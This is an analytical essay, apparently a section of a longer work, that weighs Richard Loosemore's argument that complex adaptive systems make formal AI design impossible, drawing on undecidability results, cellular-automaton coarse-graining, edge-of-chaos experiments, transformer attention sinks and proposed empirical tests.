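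Gu and colleagues mention a consequence of undecidability that Chaitin has emphasised: for any fixed set of reliable axioms, some programs never stop, although no proof from those axioms shows it. If such proofs always existed, a computer could solve the halting problem by running a program while listing every possible proof. But a designer does not have to build one of the unprovable programs. Cook, for example, had to choose starting rows for his proof and show that their patterns would collide in the right way for ever. He derived the global behaviour of carefully chosen arrangements in a system where no general method of derivation exists.

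Loosemore is certain that no equations could generate all of the regular forms in the Game of Life. Undecidability supports a version of that claim, since no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, which forms will eventually appear. But this doesn't rule out deriving the behaviour of a single machine built to be understood.

Other writers have tried to connect undecidability more closely to intelligent systems. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that every truly autonomous system has undecidable future behaviour. The proof treats the agent's environment as the unlimited memory of a computer, then chooses the agent's decision rule so that the two together can run any program. This shows that an autonomous agent can be universal in this sense, but not that every autonomous agent is, because a designer could choose a different decision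 rule. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, sketches a proof that no agent can work out, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead its own predictions are reliable, which is also a limit on methods that must work everywhere.

### From an infinite magnet to a finite machine

Undecidability can affect averages as well as individual details. Gu and colleagues proved this for the Ising lattice, a standard model of a magnet. The model is a grid of "spins", each 0 or 1, and the grid's energy depends on how neighbouring spins are set. In their version the grid is infinite, but a single block of interactions repeats across it, so a short description specifies the whole lattice. They asked what anyone can work out about the lowest-energy arrangement.

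They first designed small blocks that carry out logical operations. When an outside magnetic field fixes the spins along one edge of a block as the input, the lowest-energy arrangement has the correct output along the opposite edge. They then tiled these blocks so that each layer performs one step of a cellular automaton. The lowest-energy state of the whole lattice therefore records the automaton's entire history.

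Finally, they added "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are all 1 or all 0 depending on whether a cell is live. If the magnifiers are large enough, they dominate the magnetisation, which is the share of all spins that are 1. The magnetisation then indicates how common live cells are over the automaton's whole history. In a universal automaton, that frequency can depend on whether some program ever stops, so no algorithm can calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice from its interactions.

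This result is the best mathematical support for Loosemore's premise, because magnetisation is a simple global property and the local rules are completely known. But it does not show how common such lattices are, and Gu and colleagues note that many repeating Ising systems can be solved in practice.

The proof also needs an infinite lattice. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists consider the behaviour of any finite system computable, but argue that physicists need infinite idealisations to understand real materials, since concepts such as phase transitions strictly apply only to infinite systems. This is a fair defence of the result's importance for physics, but it helps Loosemore less, because any AI that people build will be finite.

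In a finite system, the obstacle is computing time. A lattice of 100 spins has 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, about 10³⁰. A computer could in principle check them all, but at a billion a second it would need some 40 trillion years. A ring of n cells running Rule 30 has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must begin to repeat within 2ⁿ steps, and a long enough run would answer any question about its future. Trying every state of a large machine is hopeless, but its designer no longer faces a proof of impossibility, and a clever method may be far quicker than brute force, as it is for Rule 90.

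### Asking a coarser question

Irreducibility may matter less if nobody needs the details. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tested this idea on all 256 elementary automata. Their method, coarse-graining, replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that still predicts what happens next. They treated each block of neighbouring cells as one large cell, sorted the block's possible patterns into a few groups, and looked for a rule that predicts later groups from the current groups alone. The prediction had to be exact for every starting row.

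One of their successes was Rule 146, whose behaviour looks random. Under this rule, a live cell survives only if both its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive only if exactly one neighbour is live. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three and counted a block as live only if all three of its cells were. One step of the simpler rule covers three steps of Rule 146, for the following reasons:

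1. Suppose three cells in a row are live. One step earlier, the middle cell was either live with two live neighbours or dead with exactly one.
2. It can't have been dead. Its live neighbour would then have had a dead cell beside it and would have died.
3. So all three cells were already live. Each of them survived, which means that the cells on either side of the three were live too. Three live cells in a row therefore require five in a row one step earlier.
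4. By the same reasoning, the five require seven a step before that, and the seven require nine. In the other direction, nine live cells in a row guarantee that the middle three are live three steps later.
5. Those nine cells are the block and its two neighbouring blocks. A block is therefore live after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours are live now.

The last line is Rule 128, one of the simplest automata. Under it, any stretch of live blocks loses one block from each end at every step until nothing remains. One can therefore calculate the lifetime of a solid stretch without running Rule 146.

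Israeli and Goldenfeld found pairs like this by computer search. There are 254 ways to sort the eight patterns of a three-cell block into live and dead, leaving out the two that put every pattern in the same group. A computer can check each of them against all 512 patterns of nine cells. If a simpler rule passes, the check proves that it works for every row. Experiment and proof can therefore work together, with a search finding a regularity and a finite calculation proving it.

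Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right swapped, live and dead swapped, or both. They did not know whether larger blocks would have worked.

The count of 240 makes the method look more useful than it is, because some of the simpler rules give very little information about the originals. If Rule 146 starts from random cells, one block in eight is live. After one step of Rule 128, one block in 512 is live, and after two steps, one in 32,768. From then on, the only information Rule 128 gives about nearly every block is that its three cells are not all live, while Rule 146 continues to produce complicated patterns that Rule 128 leaves out.

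Rule 110 is a harder test, as it was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible. They reduced it to Rule 0, under which every cell is dead after one step. To do this, they grouped the cells into blocks of five and counted a block as live only if its pattern was dead-live-dead-live-dead. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so it can appear only in the starting row. They conceded that this prediction was trivial. They also found a version that keeps 63 of the 64 patterns of a six-cell block, but it is hardly simpler than the original.

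Israeli and Goldenfeld give better examples in their follow-up paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). One is Rule 184, a model of single-lane traffic in which a car moves right if the next space is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and counting the cars in each pair gives a three-state automaton that still shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams. A traffic planner would want to know this, although nobody has shown that Rule 184 is irreducible.

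Israeli and Goldenfeld also simplified a universal automaton with 14 states, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, into one with four states in which no cell ever changes. The simpler version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else. Albert and Culik had left part of their rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with rules that leave the cell unchanged. A universal system can therefore be predictable in a nontrivial way, at least when someone has some freedom in choosing its rules.

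Another of their examples runs Rule 110 and Rule 128 in the same cells without letting them interact. The combined system is irreducible, but anyone interested only in the Rule 128 half can ignore the rest. The example is artificial, but it shows that a designer needs to know whether the behaviour they care about depends on the irreducible part. Loosemore expected that in a mind it would depend on that part.

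Even for Rule 30, one of the 16 failures, one coarse question has an exact answer. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that if every cell in the starting row is live or dead at random with equal probability, then each cell is live with probability exactly one half at every later step. The paper's proof relies on a lemma that is false as worded, but the result is correct. A cell is live after t steps if the starting value of the cell t places to its left, 0 or 1, plus a number determined by other starting cells is odd. Since the starting value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of that number, the sum is equally likely to be odd or even. This does not settle Wolfram's question about equal frequencies, because his row starts with one live cell and involves no chance.

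### Underived and underivable

Loosemore's conclusion about guarantees depends on there being systems whose behaviour is impossible to derive, not just underived so far. Recent mathematics suggests that a long failure to derive something is a poor reason to think it impossible.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that the number of edges needed to walk between any two corners of a flat-sided solid with n faces in d dimensions never exceeds some polynomial in n and d. It is a weaker version of Hirsch's original conjecture, that n − d edges are always enough. On a cube, which has six faces and three dimensions, three edges are enough. The number of edges matters because the simplex method, a standard way to find the best choice under many constraints, traditionally moves along them from corner to corner. As Francisco Santos recounts in *The Hirsch conjecture*, he announced a counterexample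 to the original conjecture in 2010, when it was 53 years old, which left the polynomial version open.

In 2010 the mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration to prove or disprove the weaker version, but it did neither. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof found by AI. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the disproof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. She adds that some researchers had expected the conjecture to be true and others false, while most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a proof of the sunflower conjecture on the same day. Another of his collaborations had worked on that conjecture and also failed to settle it.

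The answer to a long-open problem can be short. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, under which polynomial maps meeting a certain condition always have a polynomial inverse. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the counterexample was 216 characters long.

The Navier–Stokes equations, a local law for how fluids move, are a closer case than these problems, which are not about deriving a machine's behaviour from its parts. Loosemore argued in 2005 that if mathematicians thought some nonlinear differential equations "probably impossible to solve", then complex systems must be much worse. The Navier–Stokes equations are nonlinear differential equations, and Scientific American reported in 2026 that an OpenAI model had proved that they can break down. The proof derives a global fact from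 a local law that had long resisted mathematicians, though it does not provide a formula for every flow. It also relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows but many experts' version leaves out.

Such a derivation cannot always be found. The disproof of the Hirsch conjecture was a setback for anyone hoping to prove that the traditional simplex method is always fast. Yet Huiberts thinks it has little practical relevance, because real programs depart from the traditional method and the smallest solid in the construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. As with the magnet, a proof about the worst case may have little bearing on the cases people meet in practice.

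Failure to find a derivation is stronger evidence that none exists if people would probably have found one that did. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a derivation exists. If researchers would have missed an existing derivation 80% of the time, their failure should lower that probability only to 44%. If they would have missed it just 10% of the time, the probability should fall to 9%. Loosemore wrote that many people had thought deeply about the limits of mathematics, but he did not say how hard anyone had tried to derive the behaviour of the systems he had in mind.

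## Whether intelligence depends on underivable mechanisms

Underivable systems matter to AI designers only if a mind has to be one. Loosemore's second premise is that it probably does, at least in part, because a machine that gathers its own knowledge needs parts that keep adapting to one another. In April 2008 he posted a short list on his blog of the features he thought made such parts dangerous to a designer.

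### Four warning features

Loosemore phrased each feature as a question about a mechanism:

- **Memory:** does it use stored information about what it was doing earlier, whether 15 minutes or a million years ago, to decide what to do now?
- **Development:** does it adapt, or change its character over time?
- **Identity:** does the result of an interaction depend on which individuals take part, and not just on their type?
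- **Nonlinearity:** are the functions that describe it "deeply nonlinear", so that doubling a cause may do far more or far less than double the effect?

He wrote that these four were enough, and that people do not understand any system in nature or engineering whose components interact in all four ways. He added that no engineer had ever tried to make such an artificial system conform to a chosen overall behaviour. This was a bold claim, because a single working counterexample would refute it.

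Ed Porter asked the AGI list for counterexamples. He admitted that he wasn't certain any program he could think of had all four features, but he suspected that several existing ones did. He named Soar, LIDA and MicroPsi, which are attempts to combine the perception, memory and action of a whole mind in one program. He also suggested a grammar program by Stephen Reed that learned new words from the text it read.

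Porter later wrote that several people had replied with systems that had all four features and had worked roughly as designed for years. According to Porter, Loosemore then retreated to the claim that the four features make it impossible to design a *powerful* artificial general intelligence. Porter objected that this version didn't specify how powerful a system must be for the claim to apply. He offered Google's computer network as something that arguably has all four features on a vast scale and generally does what its designers intended. Porter was hostile to Loosemore, saying in the same message that he was often "full of hot air", so his account of the retreat may be unfair.

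A cleaner counterexample than any of Porter's is a standard way of routing messages through a computer network. Each router keeps an estimate of its distance to a destination and updates it from its neighbours' latest reports:

D(x) = min over neighbours v of [c(x, v) + D(v)]

Here D(x) is router x's estimate and c(x, v) is the length assigned to the link from x to v. The routers have memory, because they store these reports, and they adapt when a link fails. Each has its own address and neighbours, and taking a minimum is nonlinear. Yet computer scientists can prove that if a route exists and the links stay the same for long enough, every estimate settles on the true shortest distance.

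Loosemore could answer that updating a table is too simple to count as development and that a minimum is not *deeply* nonlinear. But then his list would need a measure of depth, which is close to what Porter said was missing. The four features may still be a reason for caution, but they do not separate systems that people can derive from those they cannot.

### Clean theories and crowds of processes

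Thirty years before Loosemore's paper, the vision scientist David Marr (1977) raised a similar worry more carefully in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He separated what a process computes, and why, from how it does so. For example, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, can be defined precisely without reference to any procedure, and several quite different procedures carry it out. Marr said that a problem that divides like this has a Type 1 theory. The formal, top-down approach needs such a theory because it starts from a statement of what the machine should compute.

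He saw no reason why every problem that brains solve should have one. Some solutions might consist of many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". He called this a Type 2 theory. His leading candidate was protein folding. As a chain of amino acids moves about in water, only a few of the possible interactions determine what happens at any moment. A simplified theory has to leave out some interactions, so it will fail if most interactions are crucial at some stage.

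Marr suspected that parts of the mind are like this too. Béla Julesz had proposed an elegant theory that people tell visual textures apart using simple statistics of brightness at single points and pairs of points. Julesz then found textures that differ in these statistics but look the same. Marr proposed replacing the theory with a collection of rather messy grouping processes, some with seemingly arbitrary preferences for vertical or horizontal arrangements. He thought that English grammar might also be a set of wired-in conventions for turning thoughts into a string of words, with no deep principle behind it.

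This gives Loosemore's premise some support, but Marr drew different conclusions from it. He asked his question about each problem separately, so on his view depth perception might have a clean theory even if grammar has none. He also warned that nobody can be sure a clean theory is missing, because a large, clumsy program that works may contain one that is obscured by its many programming decisions. He therefore advised researchers to start with problems that probably had clean theories.

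In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, without a clean theory of folding or a simulation of the chain's movements. DeepMind had trained its neural network on more than 100,000 structures that other scientists had already measured. So the lack of a clean theory need not prevent prediction when there are plenty of past cases to learn from, but the designer of the first machine of a new kind has none.

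Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a reason to expect that evolved systems will be easier to understand than Loosemore feared. Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one and ten of those into a watch, so he loses little work when interrupted. Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which supports his argument just as well. He argued that evolution likewise produces complex forms much faster when it can build them from simpler, stable ones.

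Systems built this way tend to be what he called nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within each unit and only weakly between units. His example was a well-insulated building with good walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If all the cubicles hold the same amount of air, their temperatures follow

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where Tᵢ is the temperature of cubicle i, and rᵢⱼ, the rate at which heat passes between cubicles i and j, is large within a room and small between rooms. After a few hours the cubicles in each room are at nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. The rooms even out over several days. During those days one thermometer per room is enough to predict what the building will do. The weak links make an accurate coarse-graining possible.

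On this argument, evolution would rarely have produced anything like Loosemore's concept-builders, which resemble Tempus's watches because they work only when all of them are in balance. Although the argument suggests where a designer can divide a system, it doesn't guarantee that anyone can derive what happens inside each unit. The parable also doesn't rule out evolution adding strong links between units after the whole is working. Simon was unsure how much the prevalence of systems that divide into units shows. He wrote that important systems without this structure might exist and largely escape people's observation and understanding.

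### The edge of chaos

Loosemore's complex systems are the few that neither behave chaotically nor freeze. In the 1980s some researchers proposed that useful computation happens in such systems. Christopher Langton argued that a system needs some order to store information and some disorder to transmit it, so sophisticated computation is most likely near the transition between order and disorder. If that were true of intelligence, a designer would have to work with the systems that Loosemore called complex.

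Langton described each cellular automaton by a number, λ. For automata whose cells are live or dead, λ is the fraction of entries in the rule table that make a cell live. Rules with λ near 0 or 1 usually settle down quickly, while rules with λ near one half usually look chaotic.

In 1988 Norman Packard tested the idea by evolving cellular automata. Each cell's next state depended on its own state and those of three neighbours on either side, which makes 2⁷, or 128, possible patterns and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible rules. The task was to make every cell live if more than half of the cells in the starting row were live, and every cell dead otherwise. This is hard because each update uses the states of only seven cells. Packard scored a population of random rules, threw out the worst, replaced them with mixtures and mutations of the rest, and repeated this for 100 generations. The surviving rules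 clustered around λ values of 0.24 and 0.83. The transitions to chaos lay at roughly 0.25 and 0.80, so he concluded that evolution favours rules at the edge of chaos.

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment 30 times, with 100 rules in each population and rows of 149 cells. Their rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none remained in the regions where Packard's had clustered. They could not obtain some of his settings, such as the mutation rate, so they could not rule out that different settings explained the different results, but small changes to their own settings did not alter the overall result.

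They also argued that good rules should be nowhere near the edge. Suppose a rule makes cells dead more often than live, so that λ is below one half. In some rows with a live majority, the rule will reduce the number of live cells. If that number falls below half, a rule that otherwise does the task correctly will then make every cell dead, which is the wrong answer. Because swapping live and dead leaves the task unchanged, the same reasoning applies in reverse when λ is above one half. Rules that do the task well should therefore have λ close to one half.

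A rule that Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had devised for other purposes has λ of exactly one half. It scored about 0.98 out of 1 on the task, while the best of the bred rules reached 0.95. Most rules with this λ look chaotic, but this one does not behave chaotically. λ was therefore a poor guide to this useful rule, because it indicates only how typical rules behave. Loosemore's premise is open to the same objection, since he inferred how an intelligent system must behave from how systems of adapting parts usually behave.

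The experiment covers one task and one small family of automata, so it does not settle whether intelligence needs complexity. But it does remove what had looked like experimental evidence for that claim.

### The claim that human-level AI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith make a much stronger claim than Loosemore. They hold that nobody can model the brain mathematically on a computer, and that the only way to engineer human-level AI is to emulate the human nervous system in software, which would require such a model. They say that machines will "not ever" match even a crow's general cognitive performance, and they compare the goal to a perpetual motion machine.

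William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that the complex-systems argument shows only a limit of present methods. He pointed to its wording, in which complex systems do not suit "any known type of mathematical model", whereas a proof of impossibility would have to cover unknown types as well. He also questioned whether AI needs an emulation, which reproduces the inner steps of a process, when a simulation that produces similar results by other means might be enough. He added that AI does not have to predict the world perfectly, since people cope with imperfect predictions.

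Jonathan Simon, in a review of the book for Philosophie.ch, compared the problem to modelling hurricanes. Forecasters may never predict to the minute when a particular storm will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, an AI could have human-level intelligence without being a copy of any particular person. He also argued that neural networks may have several of the features by which Landgrebe and Smith define complex systems, at least during training. For example, their parameters keep changing, and small differences can lead to different outcomes.

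This second point is the most serious objection, because if engineers can make a complex system by training it, they don't need a mathematical model of it first. The objection doesn't refute Loosemore's argument, since he never denied that people could build such a system by experiment.

According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith also treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and they argue that machines cannot achieve it, a claim people can now check. They hold that no collection of past conversations is a representative sample from which a machine could learn, because every conversation depends on the speakers' intentions and circumstances. The philosopher Ernie Lepore put the argument more bluntly in an endorsement printed in their book: "The old patterns never work. AI must fail."

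This prediction has failed for ordinary written conversation. In late 2026, language models hold long conversations on almost any subject, keep track of what *it* and *that one* refer to, and turn vague requests into working programs. They can write a decent tenancy agreement between a heron and a frog, though their training data almost certainly contained nothing of the sort. Jonathan Simon thanked GPT-4 and Claude for comments on a draft of his review.

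The argument wrongly assumed that a machine needs a representative sample of whole conversations. Each conversation is new, but it is made of recurring patterns, such as how leases are worded and what herons eat, and a trained network can combine these patterns in ways it has not seen. How far this generalisation extends is an empirical question.

Defenders of the book could say that *mastery* requires more, since models still make up facts and sometimes misjudge what a person wants. They could add that a crow finds food and raises chicks in a changing world, which a language model does not do. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that a lack of representative samples would stop machines from conversing.

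### Odd parts that language models seem to need

Loosemore's concept-builder example included a system that is 99% understandable but loses its intelligence without the remaining 1%, which seems to serve no purpose. Today's language models contain parts that closely fit this description.

Most of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through dozens of blocks, and each block adds something to it. In the attention blocks, units called heads collect information from earlier tokens. Each head gives a weight to every token available to it, and the weights add up to 1.

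Researchers who looked inside trained transformers found three oddities:

- **Attention sinks** are tokens that receive a large share of many heads' weight whatever they mean. The first token in the text is usually one.
- **Massive activations** are a few numbers, in the lists for a few tokens, that are often thousands of times larger than the rest.
- **Super weights** are single parameters on which the whole model seems to depend.

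Removing a few tokens, activations or even a single parameter can wreck a trained model. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2024), Xiao, Tian and colleagues studied models that save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. The output became incoherent as soon as the first tokens dropped out, and keeping just four of them restored it. Those four could be line breaks, so their meaning hardly mattered. Mingjie Sun and others found in 2024 that setting a handful of massive activations to zero ruined a model, while fixing them at their average values made almost no difference. In the same year, Mengxia Yu and others found that a model with about seven billion parameters could no longer write sensible text after they deleted one of them. Deleting thousands of other unusually large parameters did far less harm.

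An engineer tidying up such a model might well have deleted these parts as noise. But researchers have since worked out much of what they do. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process through several models. It starts in an early block that acts as an amplifier for one particular direction in the list of numbers. For the affected positions in the list, the block's output is roughly

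λ(s · h)²

where h is the token's list after rescaling, s is the special direction, s · h measures how well the two line up, and λ is here a very large number. Few tokens line up with s, but those that do get enormous values. The amplifier's parameters include a few unusually large ones, which fits what Yu and others had found about super weights.

Later blocks only add to the list, so the enormous values stay until a block near the end cancels them by adding their opposites. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, they appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62.

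In between, they affect every block, because the model rescales each list to a standard length before a block reads it. Suppose that a list has only four numbers and that the standard length is 2. Two quite different lists then become almost identical:

```
(1000,  2, −1, 3)  →  (2.000,  0.004, −0.002, 0.006)
(1000, −3,  4, 1)  →  (2.000, −0.006,  0.008, 0.002)
```

The huge number is so much larger than the others that the blocks receive nearly the same list whatever the text is about. Sun and colleagues say the number works like an extra set of parameters. This also explains why average values work well enough in place of the real ones.

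A fixed list gives the heads something reliable to attend to. For example, one head might match closing brackets to opening ones. Most sentences have no brackets, but the head's weights must still add up to 1, so it can harmlessly put them on a token that contributes almost nothing. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. Sun and colleagues add that sinks let a model adjust how much each head contributes and push some heads towards nearby words.

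The explanation may be incomplete, because when Yu and others deleted a super weight but restored the massive activation by hand, the model recovered only part of its ability. Still, the explanation counts against Loosemore's claim that what such mechanisms do would be unrelated to what they look like. The amplifier is recognizable from its structure, and once researchers understood what the sink was for, they could design a tidier way of doing the same job.

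One such design is gated attention. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple version, in which each head's output is multiplied by a gate:

output = σ(xW) × head

Here x is the token's list before the attention block, W is a set of trained parameters, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A head with nothing to contribute can close its gate and no longer needs a sink. In 2025, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) recounts, Qiu and colleagues trained models with gates from the start to eliminate sinks and improve performance. Alibaba adopted gated attention in its Qwen3-Next models the same year.

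Gates do not always remove both massive activations and attention sinks. In small test models, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate cut the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2 but reduced the weight going to sinks by only 17%, which was within the normal variation between training runs. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a gate at a different point in the attention block cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received about 30% of the attention. Sun and colleagues deliberately separated the two effects by changing how the model rescales its lists, which suppressed massive activations but kept the sinks. They report that a designer can suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text.

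A part can therefore be indispensable to one trained model but unnecessary for the ability it supports. Loosemore's example treats these two kinds of dependence as one, because he inferred from the collapse of the original system that a tidy version might never work. When a change is made may matter too. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that adding gates to finished Qwen3 models during later training gave worse results than its own method for handling sinks, which leaves the attention blocks unchanged.

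The way these parts were discovered gives Loosemore some support. Researchers found them by examining trained models and breaking them, and devised the tidy replacements afterwards. The parts were also easy to notice because their values were so large. A mechanism spread thinly over millions of ordinary-looking parameters could be just as necessary and much harder to find. Sun and colleagues say that many of the computations inside language models remain poorly understood. In Loosemore's example, the engineer could understand only the ordinary-looking 99%, but in language models researchers can explain some of the strangest parts better than much of what surrounds them.

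## Evidence that could support or refute the claim

In 2008, Loosemore told Demski's readers that if his argument was right and the field carried on regardless, researchers would never see clear evidence of their mistake, because they could always blame the difficulty of the problem. They would adopt and abandon new approaches, and make small advances that they never managed to combine. He thought the previous fifty years had followed this pattern.

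### Fifty years of failure

By Bayes's theorem, an observation supports a theory only if the theory makes it more likely than the alternatives do. Decades of disappointing results in AI are likely if Loosemore's theory is true, but they are also likely if AI is simply hard and researchers before 2008 had too little computing power and data, so they give his theory little support.

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose someone gives Loosemore's view a probability of 0.30 before looking at the record. They think the failures had a 0.95 chance of happening if he is right and a 0.80 chance if AI is merely hard. The failures should then raise their probability to

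(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34

Someone who thought the failures had only a 0.40 chance if AI is merely hard would end up with a probability of about 0.50. The result therefore depends mostly on how likely the failures would be if Loosemore were wrong, and he says little about that in his argument.

On the same numbers, fifty years of steady success for formal designs would have been clear evidence against him. That success would have had a 0.05 chance if he was right and a 0.20 chance if he was wrong, so it would have cut the probability that he was right from 0.30 to about 0.10. His theory was therefore open to refutation, even though the failure of formal designs could confirm it only weakly.

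Language models have since ended the pattern Loosemore described. But he was forecasting what would happen if the field kept its usual methods, and the success of language models came from training networks and testing the results. That success is evidence against his expectation that a search for workable mechanisms would take forever, and much weaker evidence against his claim that formal design would fail.

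### A demand for one equation

Yudkowsky wanted more specific evidence than a pattern of failure. In a post that Loosemore copied below his own, Yudkowsky conceded that he might one day see attempting AI without complexity theory as an obvious mistake. But he wanted a reason to study it first, and by Loosemore's account he kept demanding "one good, solid, predictive equation" about cognitive systems.

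The candidate about actions was the weakest of the three that Goetz made up. Under it, an agent's behaviour spreads into ever more states, instead of narrowing, when the agent has more than some critical number of possible next actions on average. Goetz withdrew this almost at once because nobody can say what the full set of states is for a real organism. He also thought his power law would fit the number of inferences a mind makes while planning for a goal better than it fit the importance of the mind's goals.

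That version is easy to make precise. Suppose each inference prompts m further inferences on average. If m is below 1, the average chain contains

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

inferences, which is 2 when m is 0.5 and 100 when m is 0.99. When m is exactly 1, the standard mathematics of branching processes gives a power law, in which the share of chains with s inferences shrinks roughly as 1/s^1.5. Above 1, some chains never end. Anyone with a planning program could record its inferences and check.

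Goetz compared this to a grid whose sites are filled at random. Once the share of filled sites passes a threshold, a connected cluster appears that, in an infinite grid, extends forever. He put the threshold at about 0.593 for a grid in which every site has eight neighbours, but that is the figure for four neighbours. The threshold for eight is about 0.407. The error illustrates what Yudkowsky was asking for, a claim exact enough that anyone with a computer can find out if it is wrong.

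However, a successful equation would have been awkward for Loosemore. The planning law leads from a local rule, the number of inferences that each inference prompts, to a global pattern. If it held for real minds, it would be the kind of derivation he thought designers could not count on. So he had a better reason to refuse the request than his irritation suggests.

In the same post, Loosemore offered a different test. He imagined a complex-systems researcher challenging the Bayesians to show a working machine that forms more and more abstract concepts, in fields far from its original programming, by interacting with a rich environment. The machine would have to do this without any code liable to make it complex. Language models form abstract concepts, but they don't meet the challenge because their parts adjust to one another throughout training. Nobody has agreed on which mechanisms count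 as liable to make a machine complex, so Loosemore could disqualify a successful machine by pointing to almost any adaptive part.

### Emergence as an explanation

In his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky objected to people who said that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon as if that explained it. He argued that hearing this does not let a listener make any new predictions about how minds behave. He suggested deleting the word "emergent", or replacing it with "magical", and asking whether the sentence conveys any less. He did not mind people saying that something "emerges from" its parts, as long as they went on to give a specific model.

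About ten years later, a user called DragonGod posted *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. DragonGod argued that the word "emergent" does rule something out, because the parts do not have an emergent property to any degree. Someone who calls human consciousness emergent therefore predicts that single neurons are not conscious at all. The post compares the word to "recursive", which describes a procedure that applies itself to smaller versions of a problem. Knowing that a sorting program is recursive does not tell anyone how to write it, but it narrows down the possible programs.

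The commenter gjm replied that this definition covers far too much. A whole brain can weigh more than a kilogram even if none of its parts does, so weighing more than a kilogram would be an emergent property. So would a computer's ability to run Windows. People can exclude the boring cases by requiring the new property to be of a different kind, but then they have to say what counts as a different kind. Another commenter pointed to Yudkowsky's 2009 answer that everyone who defends the word gives it a different useful meaning.

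The comparison with recursion ends up supporting Yudkowsky's position. A programmer who learns that a sorting method is recursive also learns how to prove that it works, by showing that it sorts the shortest lists correctly and that it sorts any longer list correctly if it sorts all shorter lists correctly. Calling a system "emergent" provides no such method. It does rule out some explanations, such as a queen bee who directs the whole colony, but few people in the dispute over AI believed that one part of the mind directs the rest.

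Loosemore's claim is stronger than the one Yudkowsky attacked, because a derivation would refute it. Yudkowsky's essay therefore does not refute Loosemore's argument, but Yudkowsky is right to ask what people would observe if the argument were false.

### Four tests

Some experiments are more informative than the history of the field, because Loosemore and his opponents should expect different results from them.

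One kind of evidence is an advance prediction, a quantitative forecast fixed before the system is built or run. It would support formal designers if a theory of the local rules repeatedly gave accurate forecasts, and Loosemore if careful forecasts kept failing. Accurate forecasts that extend a trend from earlier runs would not count against him, because they require only the regularity he expected. Published forecasts may also give a biased picture, because researchers are more likely to publish the ones that came true.

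The shortcut test compares the computation needed to predict a system's behaviour with the computation needed to run it. In an email that Wilson quoted in 2005, Goertzel similarly defined unpredictable emergence as behaviour that people could in principle predict from the parts, but only with extreme computational difficulty. An accurate prediction that takes much less computation than running the system is evidence against Loosemore's claim. Rule 90 can be predicted this way, and would count against the claim if it were a mind. If people search hard for a shortcut and fail, that gives the claim some support. But a prediction may take little computation because it is trivial, such as the prediction that a language model's next output will be text. The lack of a shortcut may also matter little if people can quickly run the system to see what it does, at least on the inputs they think of trying.

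In a removal test, researchers take out the parts whose role nobody can explain and measure what happens. If Loosemore's story of the vital 1% is right, performance should collapse. If the machine works as well on the understood parts alone, that supports his opponents. Either result can mislead. Performance may collapse because the remaining parts learned to work with the missing ones and now receive unfamiliar inputs, or it may hold up because a spare part has taken over. Researchers may also later explain a part that has no known role today, as happened with attention sinks.

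The replacement test is more demanding. Researchers work out what they think a part does, write this down as an algorithm, and put the algorithm in place of the part. If L is the loss of the intact system, L₀ its loss without the part and Lᵣ its loss with the algorithm installed, then the share of performance recovered is

R = (L₀ − Lᵣ) / (L₀ − L)

An R near 1 suggests that the researchers have understood everything important about the part. If good algorithms keep giving a low R, the researchers have missed something that matters in the untidy original, as Loosemore would expect. A high R can still mislead, since two mechanisms can give the same outputs on the cases tested and different outputs on others.

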